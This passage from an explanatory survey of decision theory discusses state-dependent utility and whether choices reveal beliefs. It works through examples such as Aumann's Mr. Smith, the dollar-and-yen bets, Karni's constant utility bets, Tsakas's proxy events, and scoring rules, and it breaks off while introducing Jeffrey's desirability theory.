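Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, notes that Aumann had already raised this objection in his letter, with the example of an act that gives you sunshine if it rains and rain otherwise. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) makes a similar objection to Anscombe and Aumann's theory as well as Savage's. Both theories assume that the same consequences are available in every state, which "makes no sense" where there is a risk of death or serious injury.

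Suppose we keep the full descriptions but ask Mr. Smith to rank only the possible acts. His choices then fit any positive credences, because we can divide the value of each prize in each state between probability and utility as we like. The resulting utility function does not violate state independence, because no full consequence occurs in more than one state. All the evidence about his beliefs therefore has to come from his attitude to the impossible acts.

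Even his ranking of those acts would not settle the matter. Mr. Smith could satisfy every axiom and still care half as much about everything, including his wife's company, in any state where the operation fails. Savage could reply that if the failure changes how much Mr. Smith cares about things, the description of the consequence should mention it. But we would then need to know what Mr. Smith cares about before we could interpret his ranking, so we could not learn it from the ranking.

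Baccelli also objects that treating every apparent case of state-dependent utility as a case of incomplete description makes it impossible for any agent to have state-dependent utility. Yet Savage presented P3 and P4 as postulates that an agent might violate, and insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money depends on health. Baccelli wants a solution that allows for agents with state-dependent utility and still identifies their beliefs.

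### States, coherent acts and contingencies

Impossible acts can appear even when the consequences are sums of money. Schipper defines a state by what each available action would yield. Suppose that someone can own a firm or not, and that either action may yield $100 or nothing. There are then four states: both actions yield $100, only owning does, only not owning does, or neither does. Savage's theory requires the person to rank all 16 assignments of $100 or nothing to these states, including some that give $100 in the state where neither action would. Only four assignments are coherent, meaning that in each state at least one action yields the assigned amount, and neither constant act is among them.

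Schipper considers three ways to deal with the incoherent acts and finds that each limits what we can learn about belief from choices. A theorist might leave out the states in which some consequence is unavailable, but this assumes without evidence that the person gives them no credence. One could also keep all the states and rank only coherent acts. The states in which both actions yield the same amount then become null, because no choice makes a difference there. In the example, we could learn from the person's choices whether they think owning the firm is more likely to gain them $100 or lose them $100, but not how likely they think it is that owning the firm makes no difference.

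The remaining option is to allow incoherent acts. Schipper observes that people sign contracts with contradictory terms and sometimes end up in court over what the terms require. Such contracts make incoherent acts conceivable, but they leave open how an experimenter could offer someone a choice between such acts and what the choice would mean.

*States and Contingencies* (Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes states, which resolve all uncertainty, from contingencies, which need not. But an observer can, at least in principle, see how someone ranks assignments of outcomes to contingencies. States and contingencies coincide in simple situations, such as a draw from an urn. In harder ones, the theorist must give up either the observability of preferences or the advantages of states that resolve all uncertainty.

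Mr. Smith's case is one of the harder ones. If we treat the success of the operation as a contingency and offer him real money on it, the value of the money to him depends on the result. If we instead include his wife's survival in the consequences, we can no longer offer him the acts that Savage's theory needs. *States and Eventualities*, an earlier version of the article, suggests on similar grounds that there are limits to how well observed choices can define and measure mental concepts such as belief.

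### Dollars and yen

Gaifman and Liu point out that Savage needs only two constant acts, one better than the other, to derive a unique probability. But that probability depends on which two acts he uses. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) shows this using bets in two currencies.

In their example, the states are three possible exchange rates, 100, 125 and 150 yen to the dollar. An agent can receive prizes in either currency and will exchange them at the true rate. Suppose the agent is indifferent among three tickets, one for each rate, each paying a dollar only if its rate is the true one. If we treat a dollar as worth the same in every state, the agent's probability for each rate is 1/3.

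Now suppose that we offer the agent tickets that pay 100 yen. At 100 yen to the dollar, the prize is worth $1. At 125 it is worth 80 cents, and at 150 it is worth about 67 cents. If the agent values dollars equally in every state, and its utility is proportional to money, the three tickets are worth

- 1/3 × $1.00 = $0.3333 for the ticket on 100,
- 1/3 × $0.80 = $0.2667 for the ticket on 125, and
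- 1/3 × $0.6667 = $0.2222 for the ticket on 150.

The three tickets together guarantee 100 yen, so together they are worth $0.8222 to the agent in advance. Dividing each ticket's dollar value by $0.8222 gives its price as a share of a guaranteed 100 yen, which is the agent's betting quotient in yen.

| Yen to the dollar | Value of 100 yen | Probability from dollar bets | Probability from yen bets |
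|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.00 | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| 125 | $0.80 | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| 150 | $0.67 | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

The agent is consistent. It will pay 33.33 cents for a ticket that yields a dollar if the first exchange rate holds, or 40.54 yen for a ticket that yields 100 yen if that rate holds. The prizes are the same, because a dollar buys 100 yen at that rate. The agent also values the two prices equally, since a certain 40.54 yen is worth 0.4054 × $0.8222 = $0.3333 before the rate is known. A bookmaker therefore could not profit by trading one ticket for the other.

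Starting from yen works equally well. If yen have a constant value and the probabilities are those in the last column, a dollar ticket on the first rate is worth 0.4054 × 100 = 40.54 yen. A ticket on the second is worth 0.3243 × 125 yen and one on the third 0.2703 × 150 yen, which also come to 40.54. An observer who counts in yen therefore correctly predicts that the agent will be indifferent among the dollar tickets.

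Both descriptions cover the same acts and rank them the same way, but they differ in which acts are constant. "A dollar at every rate" is constant when outcomes are measured in dollars, but when they are measured in yen it yields 100, 125 or 150 yen, depending on the state. Each description satisfies Savage's axioms with its own constant acts and yields a probability that is unique according to the theorem.

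We cannot avoid the choice by counting both currencies as constant prizes, because a dollar and 100 yen cannot both keep the same value at every exchange rate. If we counted both, the agent would violate P4, because it is indifferent between betting on a rate of 100 yen to the dollar and a rate of 150 when the prize is a dollar, but prefers to bet on 100 when the prize is 100 yen.

In practice, the choice of currency may be clear. Someone who spends all their money in the United States, where prices do not depend on the exchange rate, has reason to treat the dollar as constant. Someone who spends part of it in Japan may have no reason to treat either currency as constant, and their true credences could match neither column. The choice also affects the forecast exchange rate, which averages 125 yen to the dollar under the dollar probabilities and about 121.6 under the yen probabilities, although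 both sets of probabilities describe the same agent.

### Savage's small worlds

Savage had described a similar anomaly in *The Foundations of Statistics*. No one can consider every detail of the future when making a decision, so people work with what he called a *small world*. Each state of a small world stands for many states of the more detailed "grand world". A small-world consequence, such as owning a bathing suit, is an act in the grand world because its results are still uncertain. Savage hoped that probabilities derived from choices in a small world would agree with those in the grand world, but he found that they could disagree even when the small world satisfied all seven of his postulates.

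The formula is easy to derive. Let g and h be two small-world consequences, with g better than h. A bet on event B gives g if B occurs and h otherwise. Let P be the grand-world probability and E(g | B) the expected utility of g if B occurs. The expected utility of the bet is then

E(h) + P(B) × (E(g | B) − E(h | B)).

Only the second term depends on which event the agent bets on. The small-world probability of B is therefore

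Q(B) = P(B) × (E(g | B) − E(h | B)) / (E(g) − E(h)).

Q agrees with P if the difference between g and h is the same in every event. Otherwise, that difference acts as a concern weight.

Suppose someone thinks cold and mild weather are equally likely next weekend, and the prizes in the small world are a ski pass and nothing. The pass has a utility of 1 if there is snow and 0 otherwise. The chance of snow is 0.8 in cold weather and 0.4 in mild weather. A bet that wins the pass in cold weather has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and a bet that wins it in mild weather has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If we treat the ski pass as a constant prize, the probability of cold weather is 2/3. If we instead treat a day's skiing as constant, the probability is 1/2.

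Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane read Savage's anomaly as another case of two descriptions that treat different acts as constant. The ski pass corresponds to the yen, and the day's skiing to the dollar. In the weather example, the weights of 0.8 and 0.4 are chances of snow, and the agent may care equally about skiing in cold and mild weather. A concern weight we infer from bets may therefore reflect uncertainty that our description of the prizes leaves out, as well as what the agent cares about.

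Savage thought a small world of this kind was unlikely to mislead anyone in practice, but he admitted that he had no workable test for recognizing one and took this as a reason for caution. Adding detail until the prizes contain no further uncertainty would remove the effect but also bring back the impossible constant acts of Aumann's example.

### State-independent utility as a convention

An economist might answer that none of this matters for predicting choice. If two pairs of probability and utility functions rank every act alike, we may as well adopt the pair with state-independent utility as a convention. Tsakas explains that this convention succeeded because it served both aims of the early decision theorists, who wanted to predict choices among acts and to give subjective probability a sound definition. When applied economists later became interested in what people actually believe,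 they took the conventional probabilities to be those beliefs. Tsakas finds that nearly all the belief-elicitation methods in the literature measure these conventional probabilities.

He illustrates the gap with a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. She loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he does not, so the conventional probability of his recovery is 0.9. If money would be worth three times as much to her if he were well, because they could enjoy it together, her credence in his recovery is only 0.75. Both probabilities predict the same decision about the insurance.

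Baccelli grants that the convention is good enough to predict an individual's choices, except in some strategic interactions over time, but considers this irrelevant to identifying beliefs. He also rejects an appeal to simplicity. A simplifying assumption may be worth keeping when a theory depends on it and the evidence against it is weak or inconvenient. Here, the choices are the same whether or not utility varies with the state, so choices could not confirm the assumption, and economists outside the study of belief manage without it.

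The convention can fail when the probabilities are used as expert advice. Suppose Mrs. Smith would agree to the operation only if her husband thought its chance of success was at least 0.6. The conventional probability inferred from his bets is 2/3, but his credence is 1/2, so a decision theorist who reports the conventional probability will lead her to accept an operation she would have refused had she known his credence. Baccelli mentions insurers who face a similar problem with epidemics, terrorist attacks and exceptional natural disasters. They have few statistics on such events and must often rely on experts, who may have a personal stake in whether the events happen.

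The convention may also give wrong predictions about bets on new events. Suppose Mr. Smith can bet on the same operation for a stranger with the same illness, and the stranger's death would not affect how much Mr. Smith enjoys his money. He will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the patient survives. Someone who took 2/3 to be his probability that a patient survives the operation would expect him to pay about 67 cents. Tsakas lists this kind of out-of-sample prediction among the uses of beliefs, along with comparing and combining people's forecasts and studying how they process information.

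Theories about disagreement also depend on beliefs. Economists often assume that people start from a common prior and that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Baccelli points out that if utility may vary with the state, all agents who satisfy Savage's axioms can have the same prior, however much their choices differ. Assuming a common prior then doesn't restrict how people bet unless we also restrict their utilities.

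For a psychologist, the two descriptions of Mr. Smith differ even if they predict the same choices. In one he thinks his wife's chances are even and expects to enjoy life less without her, and in the other he is hopeful and expects to enjoy his money equally with or without her. *Realism and representations in decision theory* defends this kind of distinction, arguing that representations that determine the same preferences may represent credences very differently and so need not be psychologically equivalent.

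The choice of a constant prize can even change the decision if the agent does not maximize expected utility. Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld give an example with the minimax rule, which selects the option whose worst loss is smallest. Option a loses 0.5 units of a currency in state 1 and 2 units in state 2, while option b loses 1 unit in both, so the rule selects b. A unit of a second currency is worth 0.5 units of the first in state 1 and 2 units in state 2. In the second currency, a loses 1 unit in both states, while b loses 2 units in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, so the rule selects a. Someone who minimizes expected loss could offset the change of currency by changing the probabilities of the states, but the minimax rule does not use probabilities.

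## Extra evidence that could reveal beliefs on their own

The woman in the storm example bets on damage to her house at odds of 1 to 3. An observer who also knew that a dollar is worth three times as much to her after the damage could divide those odds by three to get 1 to 9, which is her credence of 0.1. Her bets on the storm don't show how much more a dollar is worth to her after the damage, so theorists have looked for this information in hypothetical choices, precautions, responses to information, bets on related events, and what people say when asked.

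### Lotteries over states and prizes

A *state-prize lottery* gives a known probability to each pair of a state and a prize, such as "damage to the house and $1,000". The woman might imagine that a fair coin toss determines whether the storm damages her house, and compare receiving $1,000 if it does with receiving $3,000 if it does not. If she is indifferent, and her utility is proportional to money over this range, a dollar after the damage is worth three times as much to her as a dollar without it. Her opinion about storms does not affect her answer, because the coin toss sets the chance of damage.

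If the agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, we can assign a utility U(s, x) to every pair of a state s and a prize x. These utilities share one zero and one unit, so we can compare the utility of a dollar in one state with its utility in another. The agent's choices among real acts still yield only a sum of terms V(s, f(s)) for each act f, with one term for each state. But if the agent ranks lotteries over prizes within each state the same way in its real and hypothetical choices, then V(s, x) must equal b(s) × U(s, x) + a(s). The multipliers b(s) then yield the agent's credences, as in Anscombe and Aumann's derivation.

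Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, require the agent's actual preferences to be consistent with the preferences it would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. If the woman supposed that damage had a probability of 1/2, she would bet on it at odds of 3 to 1. She actually bets at odds of 1 to 3, which are one ninth as large. She cares about money in the same way in both cases, so the difference must come from her beliefs. A probability of 1/2 is even odds, and one ninth of that is odds of 1 to 9, so her credence in damage is 0.1.

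Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane prove a similar theorem in the paper that contains the dollar and yen case. The agent ranks imagined acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the state and the prize, and a consistency axiom connects this ranking with the agent's ranking of real acts. The theorem does not require any prize to have the same value in every state, so the choice between dollars and yen no longer affects the probabilities.

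In 2016, Karni and Schmeidler restated the approach with two separate rankings, one of acts and one of state-prize lotteries, which must agree within each state. These rankings still cannot reveal how likely the man with no family thinks he is to die within the year. He is indifferent among all prizes in the state where he dies, so U is constant in that state and any value of b(s) fits his choices equally well.

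The weak point is the link between the hypothetical and real choices. The axiom compares rankings within a state, but does not test whether the agent weighs the states against each other the same way in both settings. Suppose that when she thinks about the coin, the woman underestimates how badly she would need money for repairs and treats a dollar after the damage as worth only twice as much as a dollar without it. She still prefers more money to less in both states, so the rankings agree. But the observer would divide her odds of 1 to 3 by two instead of three and report a credence of 1/7.

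No experimenter can make a coin cause a storm, so the woman will never have to act on her answer. Tsakas makes the same complaint about several related theories, including Peter Fishburn's 1973 theory, in which an agent compares an act given one event with an act given another. These theories all rely on hypothetical choices, which makes them cumbersome to use.

### Acts that influence the state

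In Savage's theory, the agent cannot affect which state occurs. In 1961 Jacques Drèze, who later published Aumann's letter, began to study agents who can. Economists call this situation *moral hazard*, a term from insurance, where a fully insured homeowner may take fewer precautions against fire.

Influence helps because precautions show how much someone cares about a state. Suppose the woman can close storm shutters without expense or effort, and closing them halves the risk of damage. Without insurance, she closes them. If she would receive a large enough payment after damage, she prefers to leave them open. At some payment in between, she is indifferent. The shutters affect only the chance of damage, so with that payment she must be equally well off whether or not damage occurs.

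Suppose she finds damage and no damage equally good when she would receive $6,000 after damage and nothing otherwise, and also when she would receive $7,000 after damage and $3,000 otherwise. The second pair pays $1,000 more after damage and $3,000 more otherwise, so if her utility is proportional to money, a dollar is worth three times as much to her after damage. If she bets on damage at odds of 1 to 3 when the shutters are closed, her credence in damage in that case is 0.1.

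Drèze's own theory uses the timing of lotteries to detect an agent's influence over events. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, explains that Drèze dropped Anscombe and Aumann's "reversal of order" axiom, under which an agent does not care whether it learns the result of a lottery before or after it learns the state. Suppose a tennis player can set her probability of winning a match anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A coin toss determines whether she gets a ticket that pays if she wins or one that pays if she loses, and she cares only about the money. If she sees the result before the match, she can play to suit her ticket, which will then pay with probability 0.6. If she sees it afterwards, the probability is 0.5 however she plays, so she would prefer to see it first. Karni notes that Drèze does not specify how the agent exerts its influence.

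Baccelli restates Drèze's main insight in a simpler form. The agent's probabilities now depend on the act, because it will influence events differently according to what it stands to gain. Writing p_f(s) for the probability of state s under act f, the value of the act is

w(f) = Σ p_f(s) × u(f(s)).

Suppose an observer tries the usual trade, multiplying the probability of each state by some positive number d(s) and dividing the utility in that state by the same number. The new probabilities must add up to one for every act, so the observer needs

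Σ d(s) × p_f(s) = 1 for every act f.

Setting every d(s) to 1 always satisfies these equations. In ordinary expected-utility theory, all acts share the same probabilities, so there is only one equation, and many other solutions exist. Each act with different probabilities may add another equation. Baccelli's proposition is that no alternative description exists if the agent's probability vectors include as many linearly independent ones as there are states. (Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others.)

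He illustrates this with three states and two possible agents. The last column shows the total probability if we multiply the probabilities of the three states by 2, 1 and 2/3.

| Agent | Probabilities under each act | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1 |
| First | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1 |
| First | 1/12, 2/3, 1/4 | 1 |
| Second | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1 |
| Second | 5/8, 1/8, 1/4 | 37/24 |
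| Second | 3/10, 1/10, 3/5 | 11/10 |

The first agent's middle vector is the average of the other two, so only two of the three are independent. Rescaling gives the probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), which describe the agent just as well if its concern weights for the three states are 1/2, 1 and 3/2. The second agent's vectors are all independent. The same rescaling gives totals greater than one, so the results are not probabilities. No other rescaling works either, so utility must be the same in every state.

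The proposition needs strong assumptions. The agent must be able to influence the state at no cost, or at a cost that is the same whatever it does. Its probabilities must come from a finite collection in which every state has a positive probability. There must be a best and a worst act. Baccelli fixes their values at 1 and 0 so that any rival description must give each act the same expected utility as the original does. Utility may vary with the state but not with the act. Baccelli grants that all these assumptions restrict behaviour, and offers the proposition as proof that identification is possible in some cases.

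### Identification without influence

Drèze and Aldo Rustichini wrote in 2004 that probabilities and state-dependent utilities can be separated only to the extent that the agent can influence the states. Baccelli disagrees. His equations require probabilities that vary from act to act, but the variation does not have to come from the agent's influence.

Maxmin expected utility, for example, also makes the probabilities depend on the act. Most interpreters of the theory take the agent's set of probability functions to represent uncertainty about the probabilities, and assume that the agent has no control over the state. In the earlier example, where the first of two states had a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, the extreme members of the set are (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4), and the agent uses one or the other depending on which state is worse for it under the act. A rescaling would have to satisfy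 both

1/4 × d(1) + 3/4 × d(2) = 1 and 3/4 × d(1) + 1/4 × d(2) = 1,

and the only solution is d(1) = d(2) = 1. The agent's choices therefore fit only one set of probability functions, as long as utility does not depend on the act.

Baccelli uses the same point against Drèze's own model. The model makes the same predictions as a theory in which the agent judges each act by its highest expected utility across a set of probability distributions. The tennis player who wants to see the coin before her match may be an optimist who expects to win whenever she holds a ticket on winning and to lose whenever she holds one on losing. She may have no unusual control over her play.

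The argument does not help with an agent who maximizes expected utility in the ordinary way, since such an agent uses the same probabilities for every act. Baccelli finds this awkward because many philosophers and economists regard expected utility as the standard of rational choice. He also doubts that a set of probabilities inferred from maxmin choices measures belief alone. A cautious person and a person with little information may both act as if they had a wide set, so the set may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as the person's beliefs.

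Whether choices reveal beliefs thus depends on the form of the beliefs and even on their content, since only some maxmin agents have enough independent probability vectors. Baccelli calls the lack of a more straightforward answer "an admission of failure" for the attempt to base belief on choice. Tsakas reports that other researchers have also found that, outside expected utility, the problem disappears in some models and persists in others.

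*A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility* (Hill, 2019) covers a broader class of agents, who may be unsure of their tastes as well as the probabilities. Someone buying health insurance, for example, may be unsure both how likely an illness is and what money would be worth to them if they had it. Hill's agent has a set of probability functions and, for each state, a set of utility functions, and judges an act by the lowest value each set gives. Hill proves that the set of probability functions is unique.

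To obtain this result, Hill needs a replacement for constant acts, which no longer have the same value in every state. He uses the act that gives the best available consequence in each state, the act that gives the worst, and lotteries between them. His representation assigns each of these acts a utility that is the same in every state. This is much like assuming that winning the top prize is equally good whatever happens. For the downhearted Mr. Smith, it would stretch the utilities after his wife's death to match those if she survives. The probability of her survival would then come out as 2/3, as it does with Savage's method, instead of 1/2.

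### Actions combined with information

We could infer the woman's credence from the shutters only because she didn't mind closing them. If closing them is a nuisance, her indifference at a certain payment may mean that the nuisance exactly cancels the benefit. Karni solves this problem by also considering what the agent would do after receiving information.

Suppose closing the shutters lowers the chance of damage from 0.2 to 0.1 after a mild forecast, and from 0.8 to 0.4 after a severe one. Let D be her utility without damage minus her utility with it, given the payments she would receive, and k the nuisance of closing the shutters. The net benefit of closing them is 0.1 × D − k after the mild forecast and 0.4 × D − k after the severe one. These are equal only if D is zero. So if the strength of her preference for closing the shutters does not depend on the forecast, the payments must make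 her equally well off with and without damage. Karni calls such a set of payments a *constant utility bet*.

In Karni's theory, the agent ranks complete plans, which specify an action and a bet for each possible observation and for the case where no information arrives. In his example, a person learns their cholesterol level from a blood test before choosing a diet and an insurance policy. The diet affects the risk of a heart attack, and the policy is a bet on the person's health. Another example is a genetic test for a mutation that raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Surgery after the test changes a woman's chance of developing cancer but not the chance that she has the mutation.

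One of Karni's axioms requires that the strength of a preference between two sums of money, in a given state of health, not depend on the action or the observation. Another requires that information be worthless to an agent who cannot use it to choose a bet or an action. Together with several other axioms, these imply a unique probability distribution over observations and results for each action. Bayes' rule then gives the agent's beliefs after an observation.

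The uniqueness depends on the same kind of equation as Baccelli's proposition. If an observer rescales the probabilities, the rescaled value of an action and bet after observation x equals the original value divided by the average scaling factor for that action. If this average varies between actions, the rescaling changes how the agent ranks them. With two states, and damage probabilities of 0.1 under one action and 0.2 under another, the averages are equal only if the scaling factors are equal. A result's probability can therefore be identified only if some action makes that result more or less likely.

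Karni considers this important for insurance. An insurer who attributes the wrong probabilities to a client, and adjusts the utilities to match, can still predict the client's choices correctly before new information arrives. After it arrives, the insurer may offer a revised policy that the client accepts but that gives the client the wrong incentive to take precautions.

There must also be enough constant utility bets. Karni assumes that for any bet, some constant utility bet is equally good, but acknowledges that constant utility bets may not exist if the utilities of money in different states do not overlap. Aumann's example may well be such a case. If no sum of money would make Mr. Smith as well off without his wife as he is with her, no payments can make him indifferent to whether she survives.

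#### How often choices change

The woman and her neighbour respond to a storm warning in the same way, so observing how agents update on information is not enough to reveal their beliefs. But the frequency of their responses may distinguish them. In 2019, the economist Jay Lu proposed a method that, according to Tsakas, infers beliefs from how often an agent makes each choice under different sources of information.

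The storm warning example shows why frequencies help. Suppose a warning has probability 0.8 if damage is coming and 0.4 if it is not. The woman's probability for a warning is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44. Her betting quotient starts at 0.25, then rises to 0.4 if there is a warning and falls to 0.1 if there is none.

A rational agent's present credence is the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by how likely it is to have each. If her quotients were her credences, they would have to satisfy this rule, but 0.44 × 0.4 + 0.56 × 0.1 is 0.232, not 0.25. Her actual credences, 2/11 after a warning and 1/28 without one, do satisfy it, since 0.44 × 2/11 + 0.56 × 1/28 = 0.1. Three is the only positive concern weight that makes the averages agree.

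For this calculation, the observer needs the figure of 0.44. Counting warnings over many similar occasions provides it only if the woman's expectations match the actual frequency. Her bets on the warning would be misleading, because a ticket on a warning is more likely to pay when damage follows, which is when money is worth more to her. Her quotient for the warning would be 0.5, the same as her neighbour's. Tsakas considers Lu's method very promising but notes that it may require a lot of data.

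### A proxy event

Tsakas suggests replacing bets on an event that matters to the agent with bets on a related event that does not. His example is the woman whose paralysed husband may recover. Suppose the husband joins a clinical trial, with an even chance of getting a new drug or a placebo, and nobody tells her which he got. She cares a great deal whether he recovers, but once she knows whether he has, she no longer cares which pill he took.

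The experimenter asks her to bet on whether he took the drug or the placebo, once on the condition that he recovers and once on the condition that he does not. Money may be worth far more to her if he recovers, but in that case it is worth the same whichever pill he took. Her concern weight therefore multiplies both sides of the bet equally and cancels out.

In Tsakas's illustration, she gives a probability of 0.8 that her husband took the drug if he recovers, and 0.4 that he took it if he does not. Let r be her probability that he will recover while she does not know which pill he took. Her overall probability for the drug must be 0.5, so

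0.8 × r + 0.4 × (1 − r) = 0.5,

which gives r = 0.25. We can now work out all four combinations.

| | Recovers | Remains paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If he took the placebo, her probability of his recovery is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The placebo does nothing, so this is also the credence she would have had without the trial. The method works for any finite number of states if the proxy has enough possible results and her conditional probabilities for them are linearly independent. With two states, the experimenter needs to elicit only two probabilities.

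Knowing her credence, we can also find her concern weight. Her choice about insurance implied a conventional probability of recovery of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, while her credence of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9. A dollar must therefore be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he remains paralysed. The size of this weight does not show that she prefers his recovery, although Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, an earlier version of the theory, draws that conclusion from such a result. In the later version, adding a different constant to her utility in each state does not affect her choices, so they leave open how good either state is as a whole.

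The result can be sensitive to small errors. If the wife had answered 0.45 instead of 0.4 to the second question, r would have been 1/7, her credence about 0.06, and the concern weight about 149.

Tsakas describes several kinds of proxy. The experimenter may influence the event, as in the trial, or provide evidence of uncertain reliability. For example, the wife might hear that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is an even chance the doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses are worthless. A proxy can also be a fact whose distribution everyone knows, such as a gene that half of all men carry and that affects recovery but nothing else. If the wife gave the same answers of 0.8 and 0.4 about the gene, her credence in recovery would be 0.25, because her ordinary opinion already allows for both possibilities. Unlike the methods based on influence, a proxy works for facts that are already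 settled, such as whether a patient recovered last year.

Support for three of the conditions has to come from outside the choice data, because choices can sometimes refute them but can never verify them. The agent must have no stake in the proxy once the state is known, some result of the proxy must leave the agent's original opinion unchanged, and the agent must accept the announced probabilities. In the drug-trial example, the drug must have no side effects that the wife would care about, and the husband must not know that he is in a trial, because hope might improve his health.

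Tsakas compares this to using instrumental variables in econometrics, where a researcher who cannot defend an assumption about one variable looks for another for which a similar assumption is plausible. Assuming that the wife does not care which pill a recovered husband took is much more plausible than assuming that she does not care whether he recovers. But a wife who did care about the pill, with a larger concern weight for the drug, could make exactly the same bets as one who did not.

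### Asking people what they believe

One could avoid bets and ask people which events they think more likely. The statistician Morris DeGroot based his theory of subjective probability on such comparisons in *Optimal Statistical Decisions* (1970). A person compares how likely an event is with how likely a random number between 0 and 1 is to fall below some value. If the woman thinks that damage to her house is exactly as likely as a number below 0.1, her credence is 0.1. She wins nothing in either case, so how much she would value money after the damage does not affect the comparison.

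Karni and Schmeidler point out that a ranking of events by likelihood has a unique probability representation if it satisfies certain conditions, whether or not it is derived from preferences. An economist who has the probabilities can then divide each term V(s, x) from the agent's choices by the probability of s to obtain a state-dependent utility. This assumes that the likelihoods people report are the ones that guide their choices. According to Baccelli, the decision theorist Robert Nau accepts that true probability makes sense only as a primitive concept, which people reveal through "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Economists who use such reports would have to give up the aim of basing belief on choice. Some economists also doubt that people have any beliefs to report beyond those their choices reveal.

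People may also have reasons to misstate what they believe. In *Identification of misreported beliefs*, Tsakas (2021) gives the example of Democrats and Republicans reporting very different probabilities that a candidate will win an election. Their beliefs may differ, or they may be misreporting them to support their own side. Experimenters therefore often pay for accuracy with a *scoring rule*, which sets a reward based on the reported probability and the outcome. A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest report maximizes the expected reward.

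But paying for accuracy brings back the original problem, because choosing a report amounts to choosing a bet. Take a rule under which someone who reports a probability r wins a fixed prize with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event occurs and 1 − r² if it does not. If the person's credence is p, and the prize is worth c times as much to them when the event occurs, the report with the highest expected utility is

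r = p × c / (p × c + 1 − p).

A Democrat who has a credence of 0.5 in a Democratic victory, and who would enjoy the prize 1.5 times as much if the Democrats won than if they lost, should report 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. A Republican with the same credence and the opposite sympathies should report 0.4. Their reports would differ by 20 percentage points even though their credences are the same.

Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler studied this effect in 1988 for scoring rules and for other methods that use lotteries or promissory notes. They showed that a stake in the event can distort the probabilities experts report. Their most extreme results come from an example with a market in equilibrium. To see how a market can hide beliefs, suppose a trader has $100 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. Tickets that pay a dollar if an event occurs cost 50 cents, and so do tickets that pay a dollar if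 it does not. With a credence of 0.6, she will buy 120 tickets on the event and 80 against it. An extra dollar then adds about 1/120 to her utility if the event occurs and 1/80 if it does not. Since 0.6/120 equals 0.4/80, she will accept small further bets only at even odds or better, and an experimenter who offers such bets will find a probability of 0.5. A trader with a credence of 0.9 would buy 180 tickets on the event and 20 against it, and the experimenter would again find 0.5, because both traders have already adjusted their stakes until their betting quotients match the market price.

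In a 2013 paper, Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich combined theory with a laboratory experiment and found that scoring rules can distort reported probabilities in complex ways when people have a financial stake in the event or can hedge their prediction with another decision. For example, a risk-averse person who will receive a bonus if the event occurs needs the scoring rule's reward less in that case, and so has a reason to report too low a probability.

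Some economists have tried to design rewards that overcome the effect of stakes. Tsakas describes a method that Edi Karni proposed in 1999 and a similar one by Karni and Jean-Yves Jaffray. In both, the reported probabilities approach the true ones as the rewards become very large, provided that utility in each state has an upper and lower limit. The payments would have to be either enormous or hypothetical. Jaffray and Karni also suggested first measuring the person's outside income in each state and then correcting for it, but this does not work if the person cares about the event itself, as a voter or a spouse does.

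Tsakas's own proposal for this case requires only one more choice, but reveals less. After a Democrat reports a probability, the experimenter offers her two lotteries that depend on a coin. In the "risky" one, either she wins the prize and the experimenter donates to the Democratic campaign, or neither happens. In the "hedging" one, either she wins the prize or the experimenter makes the donation, but not both. The only thing the experimenter needs to know about the donation is that the Democrat thinks it makes a Democratic victory more likely.

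Suppose the donation raises her probability of victory from p to p′. Let the prize be worth k to her after a victory and m after a defeat. The expected utility of the risky lottery exceeds that of the hedging one by

½ × (p′ − p) × (k − m).

Her desire for a Democratic victory cancels out, since the donation has an even chance of happening in both lotteries. She will choose the risky lottery if the prize is worth more to her after a victory, and in that case she has also reported too high a probability. If she chooses the hedging lottery, she has reported too low a probability, and if she is indifferent, her report is accurate.

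For the Democrat with a credence of 0.5, suppose that k is 1.5, m is 1 and the donation would raise her credence to 0.52. The risky lottery is then better by ½ × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.005. The experimenter can infer that her true credence is below the 0.6 she reported, but not that it is 0.5.

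## Jeffrey's theory, in which one preference order fits many probabilities

The methods in the previous section mostly keep Savage's acts and look for further evidence about the agent, whereas the philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed what the agent ranks. In his theory, published in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. The agent never has to compare impossible acts, but its preferences usually fit many different probability functions, even after we fix the zero and unit of utility.

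### Propositions ranked as news

Jeffrey treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and an option as a proposition that the agent can choose to make true. The agent's preference ranking also covers propositions outside the agent's control. As Jeffrey remarks in the chapter *Decision*, you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one even though you know you cannot affect the weather.

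The *desirability* of a proposition X is the average desirability of the ways in which X could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if X is true:

des(X) = Σ P(E | X) × des(X and E),

where the propositions E are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility.

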